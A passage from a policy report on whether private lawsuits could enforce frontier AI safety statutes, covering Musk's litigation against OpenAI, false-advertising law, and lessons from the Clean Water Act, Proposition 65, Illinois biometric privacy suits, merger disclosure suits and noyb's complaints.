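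This reply is convincing for clear duties, such as running a named test, but less so for vague ones, where the choice of cases can shape how courts interpret the law. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring plaintiffs to disclose who is funding the case. The EU's Representative Actions Directive goes further and forbids a defendant's competitors from funding a consumer organisation's case.

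### Whether they can afford it

The organisations that care most about catastrophic risk have much smaller budgets than their opponents. The Center for AI Safety, a leading research and advocacy nonprofit, had an operating budget of $7.2 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, and no single funder provided half or more of its revenue. The ACLU and its foundation spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year but have less interest in the duties that SB 53 creates.

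The cost of a contested framework case is uncertain because nobody has yet fought one. The earlier worked example used $1 million for a case about a specific test and $3 million for one that needs extensive expert evidence. Those figures could easily be too low against a developer that fights every demand for documents. Thiel said in 2016 that he had spent about $10 million on lawsuits against Gawker, a far smaller company than OpenAI.

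A $3 million case spread over three years would take about 14 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's budget each year, and the entire budget of a nonprofit with $1 million a year. Small organisations can share the work, as LASST has done with outside law firms and the four plaintiffs in the November suit are doing. They will find it harder to get free help from the largest law firms, many of which have AI developers as clients.

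California courts can already make the losing side pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees if the case enforced an important public right and significantly benefited the public. That money comes only at the end, and only if the plaintiff wins, so a nonprofit must first find the money for years of litigation. Even a nonprofit that cares mainly about catastrophic risk therefore has good reason to begin with a case about something like OpenAI's missing risk tiers, where published documents supply most of the evidence.

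## Case record: rival developers

Rival developers have most of what safety nonprofits lack: money for years of litigation, engineers who can interpret a competitor's test results, and lost sales that a court will accept as an injury. They already sue each other, but no frontier developer appears to have sued another over a safety framework by early December 2026. Most of the record comes from one litigant, Elon Musk, who has sued OpenAI himself and through his companies. The record is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic, Google or Meta would use a private right of action.

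### Musk's cases against OpenAI

| Case | Main claims | What the plaintiffs sought | Role of safety | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* (California, 2024) | Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment | Up to $150 billion; Sam Altman's removal from the board; an end to OpenAI's for-profit status | Part of the mission that Musk said OpenAI had betrayed | Verdict for OpenAI |
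| *xAI v. OpenAI* (California, 2025) | Theft of trade secrets | Damages and protection for its secrets | Safety methods were among the alleged secrets | Dismissed; xAI has appealed |
| *X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI* (Texas, 2025) | Antitrust | Billions of dollars in damages | Background only | Claims against Apple dropped; no reported verdict on OpenAI |

Musk's own case comes closest to a safety suit. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, and he argued that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business that enriched them. He added xAI as a plaintiff in November 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024), the revised complaint accused OpenAI of abandoning its focus on openness and safety and of getting investors to promise not to fund competitors such as xAI. A safety nonprofit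 might have made the first accusation, but the second concerns xAI's ability to raise money.

Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. It found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

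The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the case gives no guidance on whether a broken safety commitment can support a claim. Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling on the appeal or the antitrust claims by early December.

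In the trade-secrets suit, xAI accused OpenAI of poaching engineers who brought confidential information about xAI's chatbot, Grok, with them. xAI's list of secrets included "proprietary safety tuning protocols", according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI was therefore suing to keep its safety methods from a competitor, while a safety nonprofit would generally want good methods to spread to other companies.

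Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI then asked for six months to investigate, and she replied that it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). In June she permanently dismissed an amended complaint because asking job candidates about their past work is routine (Stempel's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). A developer that suspected a rival of skipping a safety test would likewise need some evidence before it sued.

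In the antitrust suit, X and xAI alleged that Apple had shut out other chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple and OpenAI say the arrangement was never exclusive. According to PBS, the plaintiffs also called OpenAI a threat to humanity that puts profit before public safety. But an antitrust court has to decide whether competition was harmed, which the deal could have done even if ChatGPT were perfectly safe.

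A federal judge let the antitrust case proceed in November 2025 without explaining why. In September 2026 Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple and kept those against OpenAI (Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026)). The judge had scheduled the trial for a four-week period starting on 19 October, but no verdict appears to have been reported.

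### Safety advocate or competitor?

Musk presented himself at trial as a leading advocate for AI safety. OpenAI answered that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had sued only after founding a competitor.

The damages Musk sought fit either a charitable or a competitive motive. The Daily Wire reported that he wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, not to himself, which fits his account that he was trying to restore a charity. But taking up to $150 billion from the business would also have badly damaged xAI's main competitor, so a rival with no interest in charity could have asked for the same thing.

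OpenAI calls Musk's lawsuits harassment. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of "pretending to represent the public" to block its restructuring. It also complained of attacks in the press and a "sham bid" of $97.4 billion for its assets. In August 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims. She held that the legal protection for statements made in litigation did not cover Musk's publicity about the bid, because the publicity was too far removed from the lawsuit (Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025)). She did not decide whether the accusations were true. OpenAI has its own reasons to question its critics' motives, and it has also suspected independent nonprofits of working with Musk.

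Under a private right of action, a rival's motive would have little effect on whether it won, because a developer that skipped a promised biological-weapons test broke its promise no matter who sues. Motive matters more when the parties settle. Musk's companies and Apple did not publish their settlement terms, and the Texas court later refused to let even OpenAI see them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A rival suing over a safety framework could drop the case in return for a licence or computing capacity, and the public might never learn whether anyone ran the test. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve any settlement.

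### Suing a rival for false advertising

A competitor can already sue over some false safety claims under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The Act covers false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. The business sues to protect its own sales, but customers also benefit if the advertising becomes more honest.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court defined who can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act. Lexmark sold printer cartridges and wanted customers to return the empty ones. Static Control made parts for companies that refilled them, and alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using Static Control's parts was illegal. The Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered harm to its sales or commercial reputation that flows directly from the deception, normally because customers took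 their business elsewhere. Static Control qualified even though it did not compete directly with Lexmark. A consumer who buys a disappointing product because of a false advertisement does not qualify, and a nonprofit with no commercial interest at stake would not either.

*POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014) concerned a drink that Coca-Cola sold as pomegranate blueberry juice, though it contained only 0.3 per cent pomegranate juice and 0.2 per cent blueberry juice. POM, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act. Coca-Cola argued that federal food-labelling law, which private parties generally cannot enforce, left the matter to regulators. The Supreme Court allowed the suit, partly because competitors know more than regulators do about how labels influence buyers. In 2016 a jury decided that the label had not misled consumers, and POM lost the case.

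The Attorney General's exclusive powers under SB 53 would not block a Lanham Act claim against a developer, because a state cannot take away a federal right to sue. If Congress passed a frontier AI statute and left enforcement to officials, the reasoning in *POM* suggests that competitors could still sue over false advertising unless Congress clearly barred such suits.

Suppose a developer tells banks in a sales brochure that it ran every cyberattack test in its framework before releasing a model, when it had skipped one. A rival would have to prove that the statement was false, that it was likely to influence buyers and that the rival lost sales because of it, but not that the developer lied. In that respect the rival has an easier case than California's Attorney General, who has to overcome SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

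The hardest issue would probably be whether the skipped test influenced buyers. Tushnet's *literal falsity can exist without bald-faced lies, 9th Circuit confirms* describes a dispute over kitchen waste-disposal units in which a federal appeals court agreed that a false horsepower figure mattered because shops displayed the units by horsepower. A false risk tier would be closely equivalent if banks started choosing models by published tier, but at present a bank may care much more about price and performance.

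The statement also has to be advertising. A developer would argue that it published its transparency report because the law required it, not to win customers. The rival would have a much stronger case if the developer's sales team had quoted the report. As in a shareholder suit, vague claims and promises about future tests would be hard to challenge.

A successful claim would make the developer more truthful but not necessarily safer. A court would normally order the developer to stop making the false statement, and the developer could comply by deleting a sentence from the brochure, without running the missing test.

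Musk has tried this kind of claim against OpenAI, though not over a specific safety test. Tushnet (2025), in *court holds Elon Musk couldn't be deceived by statements he coauthored*, reports that his Lanham Act claims failed in May 2025 because they depended on injury to a competitor and, as the judge observed, "Musk is not xAI himself". His separate claim under California's false-advertising law failed because he had helped write the statements that allegedly deceived him. Three weeks later, Musk and xAI listed a Lanham Act claim again in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), but the 2026 jury did not consider it.

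### What a large developer would gain and risk

Damages alone would rarely persuade a large developer to sue, so the decision would depend mostly on the suit's strategic value. Suppose the false brochure cost a rival $10 million in profit. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the claim has an expected value of $3 million, which is also the assumed cost of a case with extensive expert evidence. The court could raise the award to as much as three times the rival's losses, but even $30 million is a small sum to a leading developer.

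A rival developer would gain the most from a suit by delaying a competitor's release. If a new model would take $50 million a month in sales from the rival, a two-month delay would preserve $100 million of those sales. A Lanham Act suit has little chance of delaying a release because the Act targets advertising. A citizen suit would have a much better chance, since the plaintiff could ask a judge to block the release until the developer had finished its tests. A rival might then ask for whichever test took longest rather than the one that reduced risk the most.

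Judges notice such motives. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring and wrote that the $97.4 billion bid undermined Musk's "claim of irreparable harm" (Fortune (2025)). A developer seeking an emergency order against a competing model would probably also face scepticism, although a clear breach of a statutory duty would help its case.

Access to an opponent's documents is a less certain benefit of suing. Musk's case revealed material that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, including Brockman's personal journal, which the jury heard about at trial. But courts often let only a party's outside lawyers see an opponent's most sensitive technical material, so a rival's engineers might learn nothing from a framework suit.

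The plaintiff also has to hand over its own documents. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) accused xAI in the Texas case of systematically destroying evidence, citing a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief that senior staff used messaging apps that deleted their messages within a week. His account needs some caution because he now works for OpenAI and xAI had formally denied using such apps for relevant messages. Even so, a developer with something to hide about its safety tests would think carefully before suing a competitor whose lawyers could then ask about them.

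Countersuits are an even greater risk. OpenAI's 2025 counterclaims brought up xAI's safety record, citing reports that Grok produced harmful content, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival*. If competitors could enforce the frontier statutes, OpenAI could respond to a suit by xAI by searching xAI's framework and reports for breaches of the same duties. Large developers might then avoid suing each other for fear of retaliation.

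Winning could also harm the developer that sued. If Anthropic persuaded a court to read ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework against OpenAI, other plaintiffs could ask courts to read Anthropic's framework the same way. A ruling that a company must not lie about a completed test would pose almost no risk to an honest competitor. Large developers would therefore probably rather sue over misleading statements than over what a vague promise requires. Contingency-fee lawyers would have the same preference, though for a different reason.

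Careful developers might sue more than this suggests, because a company that spends heavily on safety tests is at a disadvantage if its competitors skip them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, and an Anthropic representative said it would help to set a baseline for every leading developer, according to the law firm Akerman. A company that wants everyone to meet the same baseline might help to enforce it, though nobody can test that under the current statutes. But the company could also complain quietly to the Attorney General, which would achieve much of the same result without the expense of a lawsuit.

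### Would smaller firms be freer to sue?

Akerman estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold could sue one of these companies over its framework without defending a framework of its own, and a strict ruling would not bind the smaller developer. The smaller developer would still face some legal risk, because California's reporting duties cover some smaller developers and the Lanham Act applies to businesses of any size.

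A small developer would struggle to show enough lost sales, because customers who leave one large developer will mostly go to another. Suppose a false safety claim diverts $100 million of sales to a large developer, and a small firm has 2 per cent of the rest of the market. The small firm would lose about $2 million in sales and less than that in profit, which may not cover the cost of a case.

Small firms are also vulnerable to retaliation that has nothing to do with safety law, because many build their products on a large developer's models or hope that one will invest in them or buy them. Losing a lawsuit could also be expensive. OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees for the trade-secrets case, which OpenAI says "should never have been filed" (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). A bill that size might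 put a start-up out of business, though SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can easily afford it.

A small specialist could still have a good case in a narrow market. If only two companies sell models for designing proteins, and one wins customers by falsely claiming to have tested for biological-weapons risks, the other can plausibly argue that it lost those sales. Under *Lexmark*, a firm that sells safety testing might also be able to sue a developer that damaged its business by falsely telling customers its tests were unreliable. Statutory damages or fee-shifting would make more of these cases affordable, but would also make it cheaper for a struggling company to sue a successful one over a minor breach.

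### Suing to remove duties

Developers also sue to remove safety rules. xAI sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law that would have required AI developers to guard against discrimination by their systems. It argued that the law's definition of discrimination was politicised and contradictory, and would force developers to take sides in a political dispute. The US government joined the case against Colorado. The state then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with the narrower SB 26-189.

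The lawsuit may not have caused the repeal. Akerman points out that the governor had expressed reservations from the start, that industry had been pressing for changes for years, and that the legislature might have replaced the law anyway. xAI has also challenged California's law on disclosing training data, in *xAI v. Bonta*.

xAI's complaint in Colorado warned that whoever controls the dominant AI models could quietly change what people accept as true. As in the antitrust suit against OpenAI, the company described a danger from AI in support of a claim about something else, in this case freedom from a regulation.

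A developer has a simpler reason to challenge a duty than to enforce one against a competitor. If it wins, it no longer has to comply, and its competitors have no reason to retaliate because they benefit too. A private right of action could strengthen that incentive by adding the threat of class actions over each duty. Developers that now tolerate SB 53, which has modest penalties and a single enforcer, might then decide it is worth challenging in court.

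## Other private-enforcement laws: who sued and over what

No legislature has let outsiders enforce the safety duties in a frontier AI statute, but many have let them enforce other laws, in some cases for half a century. Under five such laws, lawyers who could collect large fees mostly brought cases that were easy to repeat. Nonprofits that could keep little beyond their costs brought far fewer cases, but some of those forced large companies to change their practices.

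### The Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 makes violations unusually easy to prove. A factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit, which typically sets a numerical limit for each pollutant. The operator has to measure its discharges and report them to the authorities, and the reports are public. A plaintiff only has to compare the reported figure with the limit, and courts rarely let a company escape by arguing that its own figures were wrong.

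Environmental groups have used these reports heavily. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, studied federal environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016. When environmental groups sued polluters directly, more than 85 per cent of their cases were under the Clean Water Act. A few groups filed many of the cases. In a sample of suits against polluters, the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance brought 40 per cent of those in California, and two groups brought about 75 per cent of those in Washington state.

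Plaintiffs must give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice before they sue. In *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, Gardner (2025) analysed the notices sent from 2003 to 2012. Well over half came from plaintiffs who sent more than one a year, and more than a third came from groups that sent at least 50 over the decade.

As is usual in citizen suits, the plaintiffs can recover their legal fees but do not keep any penalties. A settlement may require the polluter to pay for environmental projects, sometimes overseen by the plaintiff group. Gardner regards these payments as an informal substitute for a reward.

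Critics say fees drive some of the litigation anyway. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes suits over stormwater from industrial sites in California as a recurring, fee-driven business for a few environmental groups and even fewer law firms. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found little sign of this nationally. Expected fees did not predict where plaintiffs filed pollution cases, and environmental groups won more often than other plaintiffs, which suggests they chose their cases carefully. But the fee data came mostly from suits against the federal government, so they are weaker evidence about suits against companies.

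The violations in these suits were more serious than a missing document, because discharging too much mercury is what the Clean Water Act exists to prevent. But not every violation did damage, as *Laidlaw* showed.

Private plaintiffs also did little to fill the gaps officials left. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun estimate that private plaintiffs filed about 80 suits a year against polluters under the three main pollution statutes, while federal agencies issued about 2,500 orders. The suits clustered in states with many environmental groups, with few in heavily industrial Texas and Louisiana. Gardner found that organised groups were less likely to act where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did little enforcement. One likely reason is that the groups relied on violations the agency had already identified.

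A published safety framework gives a plaintiff much less to work with than a discharge report does. A discharge report contains a measurement that a plaintiff can compare with the limit the government set in the permit. An AI developer chooses what to promise in its framework, and its transparency report may contain only a summary of its own assessment. The developer could, for example, promise "appropriate controls" on a risk and later report that its controls had been appropriate.

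The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers came closer to a Clean Water Act case, because OpenAI had promised a specific rating for every new model. Legislators could create more claims of this kind by requiring developers to publish which tests they run, the results, and the threshold at which they would act. Private plaintiffs could then enforce a catastrophic-risk duty almost as easily as a filing deadline.

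### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private plaintiffs can sue if officials do not act within 60 days of a notice, and they keep a quarter of the penalty and recover their legal fees. They don't have to show that the chemical made anyone ill.

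Under Proposition 65, a plaintiff can buy a product, send it to a laboratory and demand a settlement if it contains a listed chemical and has no warning. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* shows which plaintiffs did this most often. The averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Plaintiff | Settlements | Total paid | Average | Share for lawyers' fees and costs |
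|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of Brodsky & Smith | 147 | $2.9 million | $19,700 | 92% |
| Clients of the Chanler Group | 136 | $3.5 million | $26,000 | 88% |
| Ecological Alliance | 125 | $1.7 million | $13,500 | 93% |
| Shefa LMV | 79 | $1.4 million | $17,300 | 85% |
| Center for Environmental Health | 56 | $7.3 million | $130,500 | 70% |
| All plaintiffs | 829 | $35.2 million | $42,400 | 77.5% |

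The first four plaintiffs or groups of clients reached 59 per cent of the settlements but collected only 27 per cent of the money. Their typical case was small enough that a business would settle readily, because fighting it would have cost more. The Center for Environmental Health, an established nonprofit, reached fewer but much larger settlements.

The lawyers' share looks worse than it is because plaintiffs do not seek compensation for injured customers under this law, so businesses pay little besides legal fees, penalties and some payments for related work. The Attorney General's summary also omits the value of any promise to remove a chemical or add a warning, though such a promise may be the most useful part of a settlement.

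Private enforcement of Proposition 65 has grown since then. *Proposition 65* (2025), a paper from CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, cites Attorney General data showing more than 1,300 settlements in 2024, worth about $101 million. The National Law Review reports that about 40 private enforcers sent 5,398 notices that year, an average of roughly 135 each. Lawyers can reuse their work on one chemical against many brands. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 lawsuits in 2025 over a single ingredient in cosmetics and other personal care products.

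Most of these plaintiffs evidently look for cases they can win cheaply, but the violations are often real. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) criticises "quick settlements with ample attorney's fees" but accepts that the suits involve actual violations. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sponsored the bill to control settlements, says enforcement has led companies to reformulate products, greatly reducing exposure to lead and other toxic chemicals in goods such as infant formula and children's jewellery.

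He also gave legislators an example of a private settlement that would have made things worse, a 2024 agreement with Bumble Bee Foods that he argued allowed exposure to a chemical to rise significantly without requiring a warning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). The bill became law on 27 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). The version the Senate committee analysed required a judge to find that a settlement benefits the public before approving it, and let the judge approve the rest of a settlement while reconsidering the lawyers' fees. A frontier AI statute could include both rules from the start.

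Proposition 65 improves products partly because a company can avoid the warning by removing the chemical. But a frontier developer must publish a transparency report however safe its model is, so suing over a missing report would put less pressure on the developer to reduce the underlying risk, unless it expected the contents to embarrass it. Developers might also publish too much, as many Californian businesses have. CalChamber complains that consumers have learned to ignore warnings because they appear on products with negligible risk, and a developer could similarly bury an important test result in hundreds of pages.

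### Illinois's biometric privacy law

*Rosenbach* arose under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting someone's fingerprint or face scan. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026) attributes the surge in class actions to the law's fixed damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation and to the fact that plaintiffs don't have to prove harm.

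Class action lawyers brought most of the cases, often for workers who clocked in with a fingerprint. These cases are easy to prove because they depend on whether the employer has a signed consent form. Few of the workers could say that anyone had stolen or misused their fingerprints. The ACLU's suit against Clearview shows that the same right could also be used against a company that had collected billions of photos, but that suit was far from typical.

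In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the state's biometric privacy law every time it scans someone without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 employees. In 2024 it agreed to settle for about $9.4 million, less than 0.1 per cent of that estimate. Large potential damages can frighten a company into settling even when nobody expects a court to award the full amount.

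Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. At $1,000 each, 9,500 employees would now have a claim for $9.5 million. The amendment kept the other features that had made the cases attractive, including the private right of action and the rule that plaintiffs need not prove harm.

New class actions fell about 65 per cent, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Duane Morris in Legal Newsline. Lewis Brisbois' *Mary Smigielski Speaks With Lexology for Article About Decline in BIPA Lawsuits* (2025) put the fall at 59 per cent by September 2025. Settlements totalled $252 million in 2022, $139.1 million in 2024 and $75.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, Legal Newsline also reported.

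The amendment was probably not the only cause. Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) said other factors were also slowing the cases. Many employers had presumably corrected their consent forms by then. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to suits already pending when it took effect, according to Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*. That reduced the value of many older claims as well.

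Even so, this is the best available test of how much contingency-fee lawyers respond to money. The duty stayed the same and was just as easy to prove after the amendment, but new cases fell by well over half once each person's claim was worth less.

The comparison with frontier AI is loose because a late transparency report, unlike a fingerprint, doesn't concern any particular user. If legislators still gave every user a claim, they would need to specify how to count violations. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue that a report 30 days late was 30 violations. At $1,000 per violation, a million users' claims would then total $30 billion instead of $1 billion.

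### Merger disclosure suits

When a US company agrees to a merger, it usually sends its shareholders a document about the deal before they vote. For years, lawyers representing a shareholder would sue within weeks, alleging that the document left out something important. The company would add a few pages to it, for example on how its bankers had valued the company. The lawyers would collect a fee, the shareholders would give up their claims and the merger would go ahead.

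*Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation* (2015), by the law professors Jill Fisch, Sean Griffith and Steven Davidoff Solomon, tested whether the extra disclosure was useful. By then more than 90 per cent of large mergers attracted a suit, and most suits ended in additional disclosure alone. The professors reasoned that if the new information mattered, it would usually be bad news about the deal, so fewer shareholders would vote for the merger. They examined 453 large mergers from 2005 to 2012 and found no significant evidence that these settlements affected the vote.

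The study cannot show that every extra disclosure was worthless. Shareholders approve most mergers by wide margins, which makes a small effect hard to detect, and the threat of a suit may have led companies to write better documents. But if shareholders had learned something important from the settlements, at least some of the votes should have reflected it.

Judges drew the same conclusion. In January 2016 Delaware's main business court said in *In re Trulia* that it would approve such settlements only if the new information was plainly important to shareholders. Later that year Richard Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, wrote that a class action that pays only the lawyers is "no better than a racket". He and William Landes had predicted much the same behaviour in 1974. Many lawyers then moved their cases to federal court, where they could drop a suit after the company disclosed some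 more information and collect a fee without asking a judge to approve a settlement.

Merger suits show most clearly what can go wrong when private plaintiffs enforce disclosure duties. Companies paid to settle even weak suits because a court order could have delayed a deal worth billions of dollars. A developer about to release a new model would be in a similar position if a plaintiff could ask a judge to block the release until a report was complete. A legislature could reduce that danger by allowing such an order only when the missing information might change someone's view of the risk.

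The voting test itself does not apply to frontier AI, because nobody votes on whether a developer may release a model. The readers who matter are officials, researchers, insurers and large customers. A single researcher who notices that a test is missing from a report could make the report useful, even if millions of users never read it.

### noyb and European data protection

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, co-founded the privacy group noyb ("none of your business") in Vienna in 2017. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets nonprofits represent people in court and in complaints to national data-protection authorities. noyb has mostly filed complaints, which are cheaper than lawsuits because the authority does much of the investigation. The authority must handle the complaint, and the complainant can go to court if the authority does not.

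noyb chose large targets from the beginning. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, it filed complaints about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that the companies forced users to accept the processing of their data as the price of using the service. The French authority fined Google €50 million the following January, after complaints from noyb and a French digital rights group.

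The Facebook complaint took much longer but better illustrates the value of an outside enforcer. The Irish authority, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, initially accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed a fine of no more than €36 million for failing to explain the processing clearly. Other European regulators overruled it, and in January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. Without the complaints, the authority would probably not have had to take up the question in 2018, although users still waited almost five years for an answer.

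Even noyb brings some simple cases. In 2021 it used software to find websites whose cookie banners made refusing harder than accepting, then filed 422 formal complaints. As in a Proposition 65 case, the violations were easy to detect and the complaints easy to repeat, but noyb had no damages to collect and first gave the companies a month to fix their banners. A nonprofit may sue over many minor breaches to change a common practice.

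noyb has already turned to AI, though not to catastrophic risk. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a public figure's date of birth wrongly and that OpenAI would not correct it. In 2025 it acted for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Both complaints rest on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and both had an identifiable victim.

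An AI safety nonprofit with a right to sue might behave much like noyb, because it would also want a few important cases against well-known companies. But it would lack a comparable victim when a developer skips a test for biological-weapons risks. It would also have to pay for its own investigation, unless legislators copied the GDPR's complaint procedure. Under such a procedure, the Midas Project could have demanded a decision on its SB 53 complaint and asked a court to review that decision, which would be much cheaper than proving the breach at trial.

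### The Progressive Policy Institute's case against private suits

Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* that legislators should leave AI rules to public officials. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank in Washington. Philip Goldberg is a senior fellow there and the managing partner of the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies in product-liability cases. Josh Hansen is an associate in the firm's privacy and AI governance group.

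They accept that people with real injuries should be able to sue, and say that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already allow it. But they object to private suits over violations that harmed nobody. They argue that lawyers who can keep the money look for technical errors that affect many people, find a few clients to represent everyone else, and threaten damages so large that even an innocent company settles.

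BIPA is their main example. They cite a count by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, of nine BIPA cases in Illinois in the year before *Rosenbach*, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the year after that. They also point to a federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 for each call or text. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 per cent more than the year before. One person who tested hotels' compliance with disability law filed more than 600 suits in five years, although she had no plans to stay at the hotels.

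Goldberg and Hansen argue that public officials investigate before they sue and can match the response to the fault. An attorney general can let a company that acted in good faith correct its mistake, and save penalties for those that did not. Bonta's office said that 75 per cent of its notices under California's consumer privacy law led companies to comply. Goldberg and Hansen add that suits without injuries would slow American developers while foreign competitors escaped them. A class settlement could also harm someone with a real injury by giving up her claim for a small payment.

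They contrast an average BIPA payment of $506 to plaintiffs with $11.5 million for the lawyers, but this appears to compare one person's payment with the lawyers' fee for a whole class. If 50,000 people each received $506, the class would have received about $25 million.

Their examples also show that legislators can correct a badly designed right without abolishing it. They acknowledge that Congress largely fixed securities class actions in 1995 by requiring plaintiffs to identify the false statement and show a loss. Illinois also corrected BIPA by amending it, although it did so 16 years after enacting the law.

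Goldberg and Hansen are mainly concerned with AI that helps decide who gets a job, insurance or medical care. Someone who loses a job that way has an injury and can sue. Skipping a catastrophic-risk test normally injures nobody, so their rule would leave such breaches entirely to officials. Goldberg and Hansen would accept that result. Whether others should accept it depends on how often officials miss serious violations.

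### Violations that officials missed

Private plaintiffs have found some violations that regulators missed. In a 1984 study for the EPA, government officials said that many notices from environmental groups concerned violations that deserved action but "had escaped EPA attention", or that the agency had not treated as a priority. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun cite this as an answer to critics. The evidence is old and rests on officials' impressions, but those officials had little reason to praise private groups for doing the government's work.

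The Endangered Species Act provides better evidence. Anyone can petition the government to protect a species and sue if it misses the deadline for a decision. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun describe a 2010 study by Eric Biber and Berry Brosi, which found that species involved in litigation were consistently under greater threat than those that were not. Species proposed by the public were also more likely to conflict with development, so officials may have had political reasons to avoid them.

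A missed deadline is as easy to prove as a late transparency report. Between 2005 and 2015, plaintiffs filed 141 deadline suits concerning 1,441 species, and about three-quarters of the cases ended in a settlement or order in their favour. The government usually couldn't dispute that the deadline had passed, so the cases settled and it had to make its overdue decisions. Plaintiffs had used a simple procedural breach to get action on a serious problem. But the main wildlife agency postponed other work as a result, and by September 2016 it had a backlog of nearly 600 overdue actions.

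These results weaken Goldberg and Hansen's claim that private suits over procedure have little value, but they do not justify paying people to sue. The plaintiffs who sued over endangered species could not collect $1,000 for each missed deadline. The Clean Water Act, under which plaintiffs keep none of the penalties, has not produced the flood of lawsuits that Goldberg and Hansen fear.

Disclosure breaches matter especially when a safety law depends on disclosure. If factories could stop filing discharge reports without consequences, outsiders could no longer tell who was exceeding the limits. The frontier statutes depend even more on published documents, because they set no level of safety. A developer that publishes no framework has made no promise to enforce, and outsiders need its transparency report to see whether it ran the tests it promised. A missing document can therefore hide a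 catastrophic-risk breach, and suing over the document may be the only way to discover that breach.

The argument does not apply to every disclosure breach. A complete report filed a week late delays access to information only briefly, and the merger suits show that lawyers will sue for disclosures that nobody needs. A 30-day correction period would resolve most such cases. Legislators could then allow private suits only if the document still lacked information that a reader would need to check the framework.

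### A dozen possible defendants

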